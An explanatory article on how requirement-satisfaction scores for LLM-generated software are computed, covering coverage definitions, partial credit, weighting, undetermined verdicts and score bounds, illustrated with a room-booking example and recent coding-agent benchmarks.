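# Checking LLM-written software against its requirements: how met and unmet requirements are counted and why the counts are fragile

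## What it means to check software against its requirements

Checking software against its requirements means comparing a program with a written list of what it must do. Software engineers have done this for decades, often before a customer accepts a product. Researchers now also use it to measure how well language models write software. They give a model a specification, judge separately whether its program meets each requirement, and report the share met. A result such as "80% of requirements met" depends on the program, how someone split the specification into requirements, who or what judged them, and chance.

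### A small specification

Suppose a company wants an application for booking its meeting rooms and asks a coding agent to build it from five requirements:

- R1: The application refuses a booking that overlaps an existing booking of the same room.
- R2: When a user cancels a booking, the application frees the room, emails everyone invited and writes the cancellation to a log.
- R3: The booking page is easy to use.
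- R4: A search for free rooms returns results within one second while 200 people are using the application.
- R5: The application adds every confirmed booking to the organiser's calendar through the company's online calendar service.

R1 is easy to test. A tester can book a room from 9:00 to 10:00, try to book it again from 9:30, and see whether the second attempt fails. R2 contains three demands, and a program can satisfy one or two of them without satisfying all three. R3 is too vague to test until someone decides who the users are and what they should be able to do.

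R4 is about speed, a quality of the software rather than a function, and whether the software meets it can depend on the machine and the network. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) warn of this in their draft standard on measuring product quality, *Systems and software engineering* (2026), and add that 30 measurements give a much more reliable result than three. Even correct code can't be checked against R5 if the testing environment has no calendar service to connect to.

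The *specification* is the document containing the requirements, and the *generator* is the language model or coding agent that writes the software from it. Evaluators usually split the specification into *requirement items*, the units they judge and count. The booking specification has five items as written, or seven if R2 is split into three.

An *acceptance criterion* states what would count as meeting an item. The field's standard vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), describes acceptance criteria as what a system "must satisfy in order to be accepted" by a user, a customer or another authorised body. Even R1 needs one, to settle whether a meeting may start at 10:00 when the previous one ends at 10:00. A *test* runs the software under set conditions and compares the outcome with the criterion. Tests usually check only some of the cases the criterion covers.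 For example, the 9:30 test would miss a program that wrongly accepts a booking from 8:00 to 11:00, which encloses the existing one.

The *grader* is whatever decides whether the software meets an item: a test suite, a person, a language model that reads the code, or an agent that operates the application. Its decision on one item is a *verdict*, which can be met, partly met, unmet or undetermined. An unsplit R2 would be partly met if the application frees the room but sends no emails. Some evaluators then give partial credit, a number between 0 and 1. R5 would be undetermined without a calendar service, because the grader would lack the evidence to decide.

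### Three meanings of coverage

People use "coverage" for three different proportions. R1, R2 and R5 describe functions, and splitting R2 brings the total to five functional items. Suppose the generator leaves out the cancellation log, and the test suite has tests for overlapping bookings, freeing the room and the emails.

| Meaning of "coverage" | Calculation | Booking application |
|---|---|---|
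| Requirements implemented | items present in the software ÷ items specified | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Requirements with a test | items that some test addresses ÷ items specified | 3 of 5, or 60% |
| Lines of code run | lines that the tests execute ÷ all lines | 1,800 of 2,000, or 90% |

The highest of these figures, line coverage, is the least related to the requirements. It measures the share of existing lines that the tests run, so it does not fall when the code for a required log was never written. In *A Study on the Improvement of Code Generation Quality* (2025), a project on generating end-to-end tests for web applications, the researchers had a tool for measuring line coverage but chose not to use it, partly because some studies find no direct correlation between code coverage and defect rates.

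They reported functional coverage instead. They cited the definition from ISTQB, an international certification body for software testing, which divides the number of functional requirements that tests address by the total number of functional requirements. But their own formula divides by the number of *implemented* functions. On the booking application, this raises coverage from 60% to 75% (three of four), because the denominator no longer includes the missing log. *The Applicability of ISO/IEC 25023 Measures to the Integration of Agents* (2021) merges the first two meanings into one number, explaining functional coverage as how far the specified functions "have been implemented and covered by the testbench".

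*Breadth of Test* (Hall, 2004) defines separate measures for having a test and passing it. Test coverage is the share of all requirements that have been tested, and test success is the share of tested requirements that passed. If the email test fails, the booking application has a test coverage of 60% (three of its five functional items) and a test success of 67% (two of those three), but only 40% of all its functional items have passed a test.

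### Traceability and satisfaction

Traceability means someone has recorded a link between a requirement and the code, design or tests that belong to it. Satisfaction means the software does what the requirement specifies. Safety standards for cars, medical devices and aircraft require traceability, and auditors inspect the links.

Schlathölter (2026), in *ReqToCode*, describes a tool that creates a named code element for each requirement. Programmers refer to that element wherever they implement or test the requirement, and the tool counts the references. In a worked example about vehicle sensors, the requirement to validate a sensor's range has two references in production code and three in tests, while the requirement to log validation failures has none. The missing references for logging indicate a probable gap. The references for range validation are weaker evidence, because a programmer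 could attach them to code that does no range checking, and Schlathölter concedes that the method "guarantees structural presence, not semantic correctness". The tool also cannot detect when a programmer implements a requirement properly but never adds the reference.

A linked requirement can fail in less obvious ways. *Leveraging Transformer-based Language Models to Automate Requirements Satisfaction Assessment* (Poudel, Lin and Cleland-Huang, 2023) describes a thermostat that must run a self-test at startup when someone presses the self-test button. Three statements in the design are linked to this requirement: the system starts in an initial mode, the regulator tests itself during initialisation, and the system enters a failure mode if initialisation takes too long. All three links are correct, but none of the statements mentions a button, so the design does not fully satisfy the requirement.

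### Earlier practice

Telecommunications engineers developed a system of test verdicts well before language models, because equipment from different makers had to exchange messages by the same protocol. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1994), part 1 of the standard ISO/IEC 9646, describes the general method. A test earns a *pass* when the outcome gives evidence of conformance to the requirement being tested and no invalid event occurred. It earns a *fail* when the outcome demonstrates nonconformance or includes at least one invalid event. When neither verdict is possible, the result is *inconclusive*. The same three verdicts appear in *Advanced Testing Methods (ATM)* (1993), a vocabulary by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI's online glossary, *Testing, Interoperability and Technical Quality*, applies them to tests of whether two products work together.

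The wording is deliberately asymmetric because a fail demonstrates non-conformance, whereas a pass only gives evidence of conformance. ISO/IEC explain that testing cannot guarantee conformance, since it detects errors rather than their absence. They also left performance, robustness and reliability outside conformance testing, so it would not have covered R4. ETSI define conformance as the fulfilment of *all* specified requirements, so a product cannot conform at 80%.

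Percentages appear in the standards on software quality. A technical report, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2003), contains a measure named functional implementation completeness:

X = 1 − A/B

Here A is the number of missing functions that the evaluator detects and B is the number of functions in the requirement specification. For the booking application, with one function missing out of five, X is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. The report advises evaluators to test every stated function one by one, because otherwise they could not notice the ones that nobody built. The measure is named functional coverage in the 2016 edition of the report's successor, ISO/IEC 25023, as listed in *Metamodel Quality Requirements and Evaluation (MQuaRE)* (2020).

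The 2026 draft keeps the formula under the name functional completeness and adds a version that counts requirements instead of functions. It measures correctness as the share of functions that give correct results, and traceability as the share of functions that belong to some requirement, so features that nobody requested lower the traceability value. In the same draft, ISO/IEC caution that every reported value depends on the quality and extent of the testing behind it. They also remark that users do not typically regard a system as high-quality if it only satisfies its requirements. A perfect count would therefore not show whether people like the booking application.

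Research on automating the judgement itself was called requirements satisfaction assessment, and it compared requirements with design documents. Holbrook and colleagues, whose work Poudel and colleagues took as their starting point, split the requirement and its linked design statements into short chunks, computed how similar the chunks were, and checked whether each chunk of the requirement had a counterpart in the design. This worked poorly when the meaning depended on a whole sentence.

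Poudel and colleagues replaced the chunks with BERT, an early language model that encodes whole sentences. They joined a requirement and all its design statements into a single input and trained the model to classify the requirement as satisfied or unsatisfied. For the unsatisfied cases, they used requirements with design statements removed or swapped for unrelated ones. Across five datasets, their best version improved on the chunk method, a weak baseline, by an average of 124.75% in mean average precision, which measures how near the top of a ranking the right answers come. But they considered a requirement satisfied if the design contained all its major concepts. A design can mention every concept in a requirement to send email even if the finished program doesn't send any.

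Researchers can now put such questions directly to newer language models, without training a special classifier. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 42 studies in which language models judge the products of software engineering. In 27 of them, the models judged generated code. Only one study, by Reinpold and colleagues, dealt with system specifications. They gave models a specification and asked whether it fulfilled a given requirement.

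### From small functions to whole applications

Evaluators had usually measured generated code by its pass rate on small problems. A typical problem asks for one function, such as one that returns the longest word in a list, and comes with a few unit tests, which call the function with known inputs and check the output. The usual statistic is pass@k, for which the evaluator takes k attempts from the model, runs each against the tests and counts the problem as solved if any attempt passes. He et al. point out that writing the tests and setting up the environments to run them takes considerable human effort.

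A single pass or fail suits a task with one requirement, but the booking application has several. A program that lacks only the cancellation log would fail, and so would a program that does not start. Judging each requirement separately distinguishes the two and shows what is missing. Writing a unit test also requires knowing the name and inputs of the function it calls, but a generator that builds a whole application may produce different screens and internal structure from those the test expects. Requirements such as R3 and R4 concern the application as a whole, so no test of a single function can settle them.

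Evaluations of whole applications have therefore supplemented pass rates with other kinds of evidence. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) uses the pass rate on system tests, which exercise the application from end to end, as its functional score. It adds a weighted score for maintainability, security, robustness, efficiency and resource usage. Each of these measures depends on a grader that can be wrong.

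### Wrong verdicts and agreement between graders

A *false rejection* marks an item as unmet when the software meets it. For example, a test of R2 that looks for a button labelled "Cancel" will fail if the application labels it "Delete booking", even though cancelling works. A *false acceptance* marks an item as met when the software does not meet it. A grader that sees the message "Invitees notified" on the screen but never checks a mailbox will accept an application that sends no notifications.

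To count such errors, researchers need to know the right verdicts, and for many requirements the best they have is the opinion of another grader, often a person. So they report how far two graders agree. Raw agreement can flatter, because two graders who both say "met" most of the time will often coincide by luck. *Kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

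It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person and a language model each judge the same 100 items:

| | Model: met | Model: unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: met | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Person: unmet | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The person and the model agree on 85 of the 100 items, so observed agreement is 0.85. The person labels 85% of the items "met" and the model labels 90% "met". By chance alone, both would label 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765 of the items "met" and 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015 "unmet", so chance agreement is 0.78. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32.

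If the person is always right, the model has made 5 false rejections among 85 met items and 10 false acceptances among 15 unmet items, so it has missed two thirds of the unmet items. A grader that answered "met" to everything would also agree with the person on 85 items, but its kappa would be zero.

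## How verdicts become a score

Most requirement scores are weighted averages. For each item *i*, the evaluator sets a credit cᵢ between 0 and 1 and a weight wᵢ, and then computes:

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A met item gets a credit of 1, an unmet item gets 0, and a partly met item gets something in between. The score is the sum of each item's credit times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights, counting only the items that the evaluator treats as applicable. With equal weights and no partial credit, this is the number of met items divided by the number of applicable items. The evaluator has to choose every input to this calculation, and some of these choices change which of two generators scores higher.

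### Splitting the specification

If the booking application does everything R1, R2 and R5 require except write cancellations to a log, its score on these three requirements depends on how the evaluator handles R2, which contains three demands.

| Treatment of R2 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One item, no credit unless complete | 2 ÷ 3 | 67% |
| One item, half credit | 2.5 ÷ 3 | 83% |
| Three items, each with the same weight as R1 | 4 ÷ 5 | 80% |
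| Three items that share the weight of one | (1 + 2/3 + 1) ÷ 3 | 89% |

The program is the same in every row. In the third row, R2 makes up three fifths of the total only because its author put three demands into one sentence. PACE-Bench, the benchmark in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026), avoids this by allocating weight so that a split requirement doesn't count several times.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of splitting criteria, using medical answers rather than software. The researchers replace one compound criterion worth P points with N criteria worth P/N each, and the same grader marks the same answers before and after the split. They predict that scores will rise for criteria containing "and", because an answer that satisfies only some of the parts will now earn partial credit, and fall for criteria containing "or". If R2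 had required the application to notify people by email or text message, a program that only sent emails would meet it. After a split into two items, the same program would earn half the points, even though it meets the original requirement.

Splitting requirements into smaller items can also replace partial credit. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) instructs a language model to write grading rubrics for programming tasks, with 10 to 14 items in most tasks and no partial credit within an item, so that unfinished work appears as a mixture of met and unmet items. *Compiling Large Multi-Modal Requirement Documents into Runnable Software Systems* (2026) arranges the requirements in a tree and assigns one test to each leaf. A test passes only if all its steps succeed.

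Very small items can make grading worse, however. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that on tasks where completeness matters, graders that judged the whole with a detailed rubric did better than graders that judged one small item at a time. Something missing from the whole may not be covered by any single item.

Two people would probably split a long specification differently, and so would two runs of a language model. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats the list of items as a sample of all the task's requirements, which makes the score an estimate with sampling error even if every verdict is right. When the researchers generate several lists for the same task, they compare how the lists rank the programs and ignore how high the scores are.

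### Deciding which items apply

Some requirements apply only under certain conditions. For example, a rule about what the booking application does when the calendar service rejects an entry doesn't apply to a run in which the service rejects nothing. If five of ten requirements don't apply and the program meets three of the other five, it scores 60% when the evaluator drops the five that don't apply and 80% when they count as met. *OctoBench* (2026), on how well coding agents follow instructions, and *DoGBench* (2026), on software documentation, both drop them. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) also drops undetermined items and separately reports the share of items the grader could decide.

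Other requirements are excluded because of the limits of the testing environment. In *SWE-Recreation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to use an unfamiliar website or Android app through its screen alone and then rebuild it. They did not score anything that a single machine cannot faithfully reproduce, including payments, collaboration between users and connections to outside services, so they would exclude R5. The benchmark's 28 websites have 848 scored requirements and 438 listed exclusions.

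Security is harder to score because a specification often leaves security requirements unstated, so somebody has to decide which ones apply. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) uses a tool that selects requirements from Farinha's own security manual and passes them to the generator. Farinha proposes measuring the share of applicable requirements that the code satisfies, but does not compute it. If the tool's selection were the denominator, the share would be only as good as that selection, which Farinha did not check for completeness or correctness. The tool returned 15 basic requirements for a short Fibonacci function. It returned 41 for one web application, none of them about text patterns that take excessive time to match. The program failed the test for that weakness, but could still have satisfied all 41 requirements and scored 100%.

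The results Farinha does report also depend on the denominator. He ran 28 scenarios from BaxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a web application works and then attacks it with real exploits.

| | Without the security requirements | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that worked | 26 | 21 |
| Programs that worked and resisted every exploit | 17 | 18 |
| Secure share of working programs | 65% | 86% |
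| Working and secure share of all scenarios | 61% | 64% |

With the requirements, only one more program was both working and secure. The secure share of working programs rose by 21 points mainly because fewer programs worked. Some failed because their stricter code rejected the tests' inputs, such as a five-character password. Farinha calls this share descriptive because the two groups of working programs differ. He also compared the programs whose security tests finished under both conditions. Four were insecure only without the requirements and none only with them, which also suggests that the requirements improved security but could easily be chance.

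### What a partly met item earns

WebGen-Bench is a public benchmark with 647 checks for 101 website-building instructions. Each check pairs an operation in the browser with an expected outcome. An agent performs the operation, and a language model marks the result "yes", "partial" or "no". A partial earns half a point. *WebGrader* (2026) applies the same rule, but *WebViSE* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also publishes the underlying counts, so anyone can recompute the scores with a different value for partials.

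| Generator | Yes | Partial | No | Score if a partial earns 0 | Score if it earns 0.5 | Score if it earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 245 | 245 | 157 | 37.9% | 56.8% | 75.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 239 | 237 | 171 | 36.9% | 55.3% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 206 | 280 | 161 | 31.8% | 53.5% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 233 | 286 | 128 | 36.0% | 58.1% | 80.2% |

Claude Opus 5 has as many partial verdicts as full successes, so its score is twice as high when partials get full credit as when they get none. Kimi K3 is five points ahead of Qwen3.8-Max when partials get no credit and 1.5 points behind when they get full credit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the highest published score of the seven generators the researchers tested, but it would be third without partial credit. It overtakes Claude Opus 5 once a partial counts as about 0.29 of a full success.

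Some comparisons are less sensitive to the value of a partial verdict. Each score rises in a straight line as that value increases, so a generator that leads at both 0 and 1 also leads everywhere in between. Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi K3 at both values, so no choice of partial credit reverses their order on these counts. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max change places when a partial verdict is worth about 0.77.

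The choice can also determine whether a new method appears to work. WebViSE retrieves design ideas from existing websites and adds them to the generator's instructions. With it, Kimi K3 gets 219 yes, 279 partial and 149 no verdicts.

| Value of a partial | Kimi K3 alone | Kimi K3 with WebViSE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.9% | 33.8% | −3.1 |
| 0.5 | 55.3% | 55.4% | +0.2 |
| 1 | 73.6% | 77.0% | +3.4 |

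With WebViSE, Kimi K3's functional results had 20 fewer full successes, 22 fewer failures and 42 more partials. The published score gives partials half credit, so these changes nearly cancel out and WebViSE appears to have had almost no effect. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because Kimi K3 generated a new set of websites. Still, they would be a loss for someone who needs features that fully work, and might be a gain for someone who wants a first draft to improve on.

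Xu and colleagues use a finer scale. A fully reproduced requirement earns 1, a partial one 0.5, a placeholder 0.25 and a broken one 0. They tested five combinations of a model and an agent program on 42 of their 54 applications. The best combination, Kimi K3 running in Kimi Code, fully reproduced 22.9% of the requirements. Another 52.2% were partial, 15.9% were placeholders and 9.0% were broken, which gives:

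0.229 × 1 + 0.522 × 0.5 + 0.159 × 0.25 + 0.090 × 0 ≈ 0.530

The researchers call this figure weighted fidelity. The agent that scored 0.530 rebuilt less than half the share of requirements that its score seems to suggest. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 0.277 but rebuilt only 5.2% of the requirements.

The quarter point for placeholders is the oddest part of the scale, because the same paper reports a nonfunctional rate that counts placeholders together with broken requirements. GPT-6-Sol in Codex gets nearly a fifth of its 0.352 score from placeholders. GLM-5.3-Flash in ZCode scores slightly higher, at 0.362, but GPT-6-Sol would overtake it if a placeholder were worth more than about 0.32 points.

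The credit for a partly met requirement could reflect the share of its demands that the software meets. Half credit would then be right on average if the software met, on average, half the demands in each partly met requirement. An evaluator could check this by breaking a sample of partial verdicts into smaller demands and counting how many are met. On that basis, R2 without the log would get two thirds. But a count of demands may have little to do with usefulness. A cancellation that sends the emails and writes the log but leaves the room blocked also meets two demands out of three, yet nobody else can book the room. The credit could instead reflect the work left to do, which may be one line of code even when nothing works.

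Each of these justifications needs data. *DoGBench* caps a documentation change with a critical defect at 60 points out of 100, and it describes the cap as a policy, not an estimate based on maintainers' editing time or acceptance decisions. Such records would also be a reasonable basis for setting partial credit. A calibrated value may also suit only the grader used to set it. MiniAppBench, another web benchmark, has a pass mark calibrated for one grading model on 200 expert-annotated items. Sun and colleagues graded with a different model and decided not to use that mark. Without calibration, publishing the counts is more useful than defending 0.5, since readers can then try the value that fits their purpose.

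### Weights and caps

With equal weights, an application that allows double bookings and one that lacks a cancellation log both score 80% on the five functional items. If R1, the ban on double bookings, has a weight of 3 and the other four items each have a weight of 1, the application without the log scores 6/7, or 86%, and the one that allows double bookings scores 4/7, or 57%.

Evaluators disagree about what deserves more weight. PACE-Bench bases an item's weight on how directly a grader can verify it and how much the business would suffer without it, not on how much code it takes. The rubric prompt in *SWE-INTERACT* gives more weight to central behaviour that users can see. *RepoMAS* (2026) uses weights of 1, 2 and 3 to emphasise requirements that the initial request does not state explicitly. A generator that builds everything the request states and nothing else would therefore score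 lower under that scheme than under equal weights.

Even if a requirement has a heavy weight, a program can fail it and make up points on others. In the example above, an application that double-books every room still gets more than half the points. Some evaluators prevent this with a cap. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), each task has criteria whose weights sum to 1, and some tasks also have "blockers". If a program fails a blocker, its score cannot rise above a set level, such as 0.60. If R1 were a blocker with that cap, the application that allows double bookings would fall from 80% to 60% under equal weights. A capped score is not a plain weighted average, so readers cannot work out the share of met requirements from it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* also has gates, which are conditions without any weight, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched.

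### Averaging over items or over tasks

A benchmark contains many specifications, some much longer than others. Suppose a generator meets four of five requirements for the booking application and 18 of 45 for a larger program. Pooling the requirements gives a score of 22/50, or 44%. Scoring each program separately and averaging the two gives (80% + 40%)/2, or 60%. The pooled score measures how likely the generator is to meet a requirement picked at random, while the average measures how well it does on a typical program.

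*RepoMAS* pools the weights of all tasks and WebGen-Bench pools its 647 checks, while *OctoBench* averages over tasks. Xu and colleagues give every application equal weight, since their checklists range from 12 to 77 requirements and the longest would otherwise count more than six times as much as the shortest. This also gives Android apps more weight than pooling would, because they make up 62% of the applications in the main comparison but 54% of the requirements.

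Even when every application has equal weight, its score depends partly on which requirements the checklist's writer chose. Of the 36 requirements for Trello, a task-management website, 26 concern automation, the kind of function on which the five systems did worst. Trello's average score of 0.126 may therefore reflect the choice of requirements as much as the difficulty of building the website.

Some tasks produce no verdicts to average. In *GameASG-Bench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 47 browser games and varied the turn limit for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Runs that hit the limit too early often left no finished game to evaluate.

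| Turn limit | Games evaluated | Games that passed all required checks | Share of evaluated games | Share of all 47 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 7 | 70.0% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 32 | 13 | 40.6% | 27.7% |
| 120 | 47 | 18 | 38.3% | 38.3% |

Extra turns lower the agent's success rate if only the evaluated games are counted, but more than double it if all 47 planned games are counted. The researchers use all planned games for their main result, which is the better choice here because a missing game is also a failure for the customer.

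### Average scores and complete delivery

The complete delivery rate is the share of tasks in which the software meets every required item, or nearly every item under a stated threshold. It can be far below the average score. Suppose a specification has 17 items and the generator meets each one with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The expected score is 90%, but the probability of meeting all 17 is:

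0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17

To deliver nine out of ten such applications complete, the generator would need to meet each item with a probability of about 0.994.

Zhang and colleagues report both an average pass rate and a strict success rate for their games. First-level checks inspect the source code, and second-level checks involve playing the game in a browser. Strict success requires a game to pass every first-level check and all applicable second-level checks for prerequisites and core requirements, but not those for extra features. GPT-6-Astra had the highest average pass rate on second-level checks (93.2%) and the highest strict success rate (55.3%, or 26 of 47 games).

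One of its failures was *Diner Dasher*, a restaurant game in which the player serves customers by dragging with the mouse or a finger. The game passed every source-code check and every second-level check for prerequisites and extra features, but real drags did not serve any customers. Averaging the checks makes this look like a small defect, although a player would probably consider the game broken.

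The two measures can rank generators differently. GPT-5.6-Sol passed more second-level checks than Claude Opus 5 (91.3% against 90.4%) but completed fewer games (21 against 24). When the researchers raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning effort from high to maximum, the share of core checks it passed rose from 82.7% to 86.7%, but its strict successes fell from 19 to 18. Each configuration ran once per game, so differences this small may be due to chance.

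All-or-nothing scoring barely separates generators that rarely finish anything. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four models earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. Their partial-credit scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three. In one set of PACE-Bench results, the mean score was 66.7 but only 3 of 43 tasks counted as complete.

Setting the threshold below 100% is a compromise, but the pass rate then depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers everyday digital work rather than software requirements, 53.86% of runs pass when a run needs 75% of the points, 31.72% when it needs 85% and 7.38% when it needs 95%. But the ranking of the systems hardly changes between thresholds of 75% and 90%. So a complete delivery rate with a threshold may be a fair way to compare systems on the same benchmark, even when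 the rate itself means little.

### Dependence between items

The calculation with 17 items assumed that each requirement is met independently of the others, which is seldom true of real requirements. If the generator meets each of the 17 with a probability of 0.9, the share of applications that meet all of them can range from zero, when every application misses at least one, to 90%, when all the failures occur in the same 10% of applications.

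The 47 games average 7.1 source-code checks, 2.2 prerequisite checks and 11.4 core checks each. Multiplying the published pass rates for each type, once per check, gives a rough prediction of strict success, as if the checks were independent and every game had the average number of each type.

| Generator | Core checks passed | Strict success if checks were independent | Strict success observed |
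|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 92.7% | 36% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.9% | 24% | 51% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 64.5% | 0.5% | 15% |

All three generators completed far more games than would be expected if failures were independent, so their failures must cluster in certain games. Some games may be harder than others, and a single fault can cause many checks to fail at once.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace such faults in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*. Their 61 tasks start from existing software projects. A simulated user adds requirements in stages and reports failures, and the agent may revise its work up to twice per stage in response. The researchers count groups of related requirements. Across 12 models, the agents met an average of 76.1% of the groups at the end and fully completed 64.1% of the tasks. With about four groups per task, they would have fully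 completed roughly 33% if each group were met independently of the others.

The researchers reviewed all 263 final failures and assigned each a main cause. In 69 cases the program no longer compiled or ran properly, and 65 of those programs met none of the requirement groups. In another 70 cases the main cause was wrong behaviour in a specific function, and 58 of those programs still met some of the groups. A program can therefore score zero because of a single error, and fixing that error might restore several requirements at once, while a program that scores 75% may have a fault that is much harder to fix.

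An agent's edits for one requirement can also break another. Feng and colleagues counted 91 cases in which an agent successfully repaired a failed requirement group. In 19 of them, another requirement that the user had already stated was unmet when the revisions ended. Some of these had never worked, and later edits had broken others. Of 642 groups that had passed and were checked again at a later stage, 73 (11.4%) failed. In one run, Grok 4.6 repaired a chat application and then introduced a new error at the next stage. The error remained through the last four stages while the agent kept adding features, and the run ended with a score of one sixth. Counting each repair as a gain of one item would overstate progress unless the evaluator also rechecks the old items.

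Some specifications explicitly make one requirement a prerequisite of another. The evaluator then has to decide whether a requirement counts as met when its prerequisite has failed. On DevAI, a benchmark of AI development tasks, one agent meets about 44% of requirements if these cases count and about 29% if they don't.

Dependence between tests also affects how much a perfect result proves. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) describes a hypothetical team with 500 versions of an AI model, about ten of which are good enough to release. The team releases every version that passes all 12 of its tests. It can expect to release 0.4 bad versions if the correlation between tests is 0.2, but 4.3 if the correlation is 0.4, because a bad version that passes one test is then more likely to pass the others. Similarly, if most of the checks for the booking application only book one room on one day,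 passing all of them is weaker evidence than passing the same number of checks on different functions.

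## Requirements whose status cannot be determined

A grader does not always reach a verdict, as with R5 when there is no calendar service to connect to. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which covers evaluations of agents that buy and sell, defines evidence as sufficient to settle a claim when the claim is either true in every run that leaves that evidence or false in every such run. The on-screen message "Invitees notified" is not sufficient, because an application can display it whether or not it sends the emails in R2. Without sufficient evidence, a verifier has to reject the claim or abstain.

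### Why a grader cannot decide

Some graders read only a log of the coding agent's commands and their output. If the agent never tried out a required feature, such as cancellation, the log contains no evidence that the feature works.

Other graders operate the software and encounter technical problems. *WebGrader* separates the website's faults from the grader's. A site fails if it does not build or lacks the control that a check needs. The verdict is inconclusive if the browser crashes, the grader cannot identify the page element a check refers to, or the grading model returns a malformed answer. A timeout is also inconclusive unless the website caused it, which can be hard to establish because a slow booking page and a slow test machine may look the same.

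More evidence of how an application behaves doesn't help determine whether it meets an ambiguous requirement. If the application accepts back-to-back meetings, for example, we can't tell whether it meets R1 until someone decides whether such meetings overlap.

The specification and the test can also conflict. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, agents receive a description of a problem, and tests check their fix. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) uses a language model to list every requirement that the tests impose and mark those that the specification leaves open. For each open requirement, the model describes a reasonable fix that the tests would reject. The paper's reference data include 112 tasks whose tests may reject valid fixes, according to all three human annotators. A fix that fails such a test differs from what the test's author expected but may still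 meet the specification.

A requirement is undetermined when there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the software meets it, whereas "partly met" is a finding about the software that further testing won't change. Once someone connects a calendar service, R5 will turn out to be met, partly met or unmet. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* reserves "partial" for real but incomplete fulfilment, and withholds a task's final score while any evidence is unresolved. Giving R5 half a point would amount to guessing that the software meets such items half the time.

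### Bounds on the score

Suppose a specification has 20 items of equal weight, and the grader marks 11 as met, 4 as partly met, 3 as unmet and 2 as undetermined. If partly met items get half credit, the software earns 11 + 4 × 0.5 = 13 of the 18 possible points on the decided items.

| Treatment of the two undetermined items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as unmet | 13 ÷ 20 | 65.0% |
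| Drop | 13 ÷ 18 | 72.2% |
| Count as met | 15 ÷ 20 | 75.0% |

The first and last rows are bounds. If the 18 decided verdicts are right, the score that a fully informed grader would give lies somewhere between 65% and 75%. Let *e* be the evidence coverage, the share of items that the grader could decide, and *s* the score on those items:

lower bound = e × s

upper bound = e × s + (1 − e)

The gap between them is 1 − e, the share of undetermined items. (With unequal weights, *e* is the decided items' share of the total weight.) If coverage falls while the software keeps scoring 72.2% on the decided items, the bounds move apart and the score after dropping does not change at all:

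| Evidence coverage | Lower bound | Score after dropping | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65.0% | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| 70% | 50.6% | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 72.2% | 86.1% |

A reader who sees only "72.2%" cannot tell these cases apart. The bounds also help compare generators. If the verdicts are correct, one generator is certain to have met a larger share of these requirements than another only if its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound.

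### Letting the grader abstain

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* leaves undetermined items out of the score and reports evidence coverage separately. A language model first writes a checklist for each task from the instructions and the official tests, and every item must quote the instructions. Another model then reads the log of an agent's run and answers yes, no or abstain for each item. It may rely on command output and file contents in the log, but not on the agent's claim to have finished. The score is the number of yes answers divided by the total number of yes and no answers.

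The researchers graded 4,455 runs on SkillsBench, whose 87 tasks come from eight domains and only partly concern software. They measured how well the score separates runs that passed the official tests from runs that failed, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

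The checklist score had an AUC of 0.689, against 0.619 for holistic judging, in which the same model gave each run one overall mark. The paired estimate of the gain is smaller than the difference between those figures, at 0.056 (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.118). The checklist is probably better, but the interval narrowly includes zero. The comparison also does not show that abstaining helps, because the two methods differ in other ways.

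A separate test isolated the treatment of abstentions. Changing every "abstain" to "no" widened the gap between the average scores of passing and failing runs from 0.338 to 0.445. This is weak support for counting undetermined items as unmet, because the scores already took the official result into account. If a run had passed, a script changed every item covered by the official tests to "yes", including abstentions. It made no such change for failed runs, so the recoding mainly lowered the scores of runs already known to have failed. The researchers kept their original rule because the wider gap came from treating missing evidence as evidence of failure.

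Logs can be poor evidence even for people. Annotators who saw only the logs gave passing runs an average progress rating of 8.86 out of 10 and failing runs 7.88. When the researchers applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, the grader abstained on 42.1% of items, so the bounds are 42 points apart. In 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful run on the same task, both runs got the same score.

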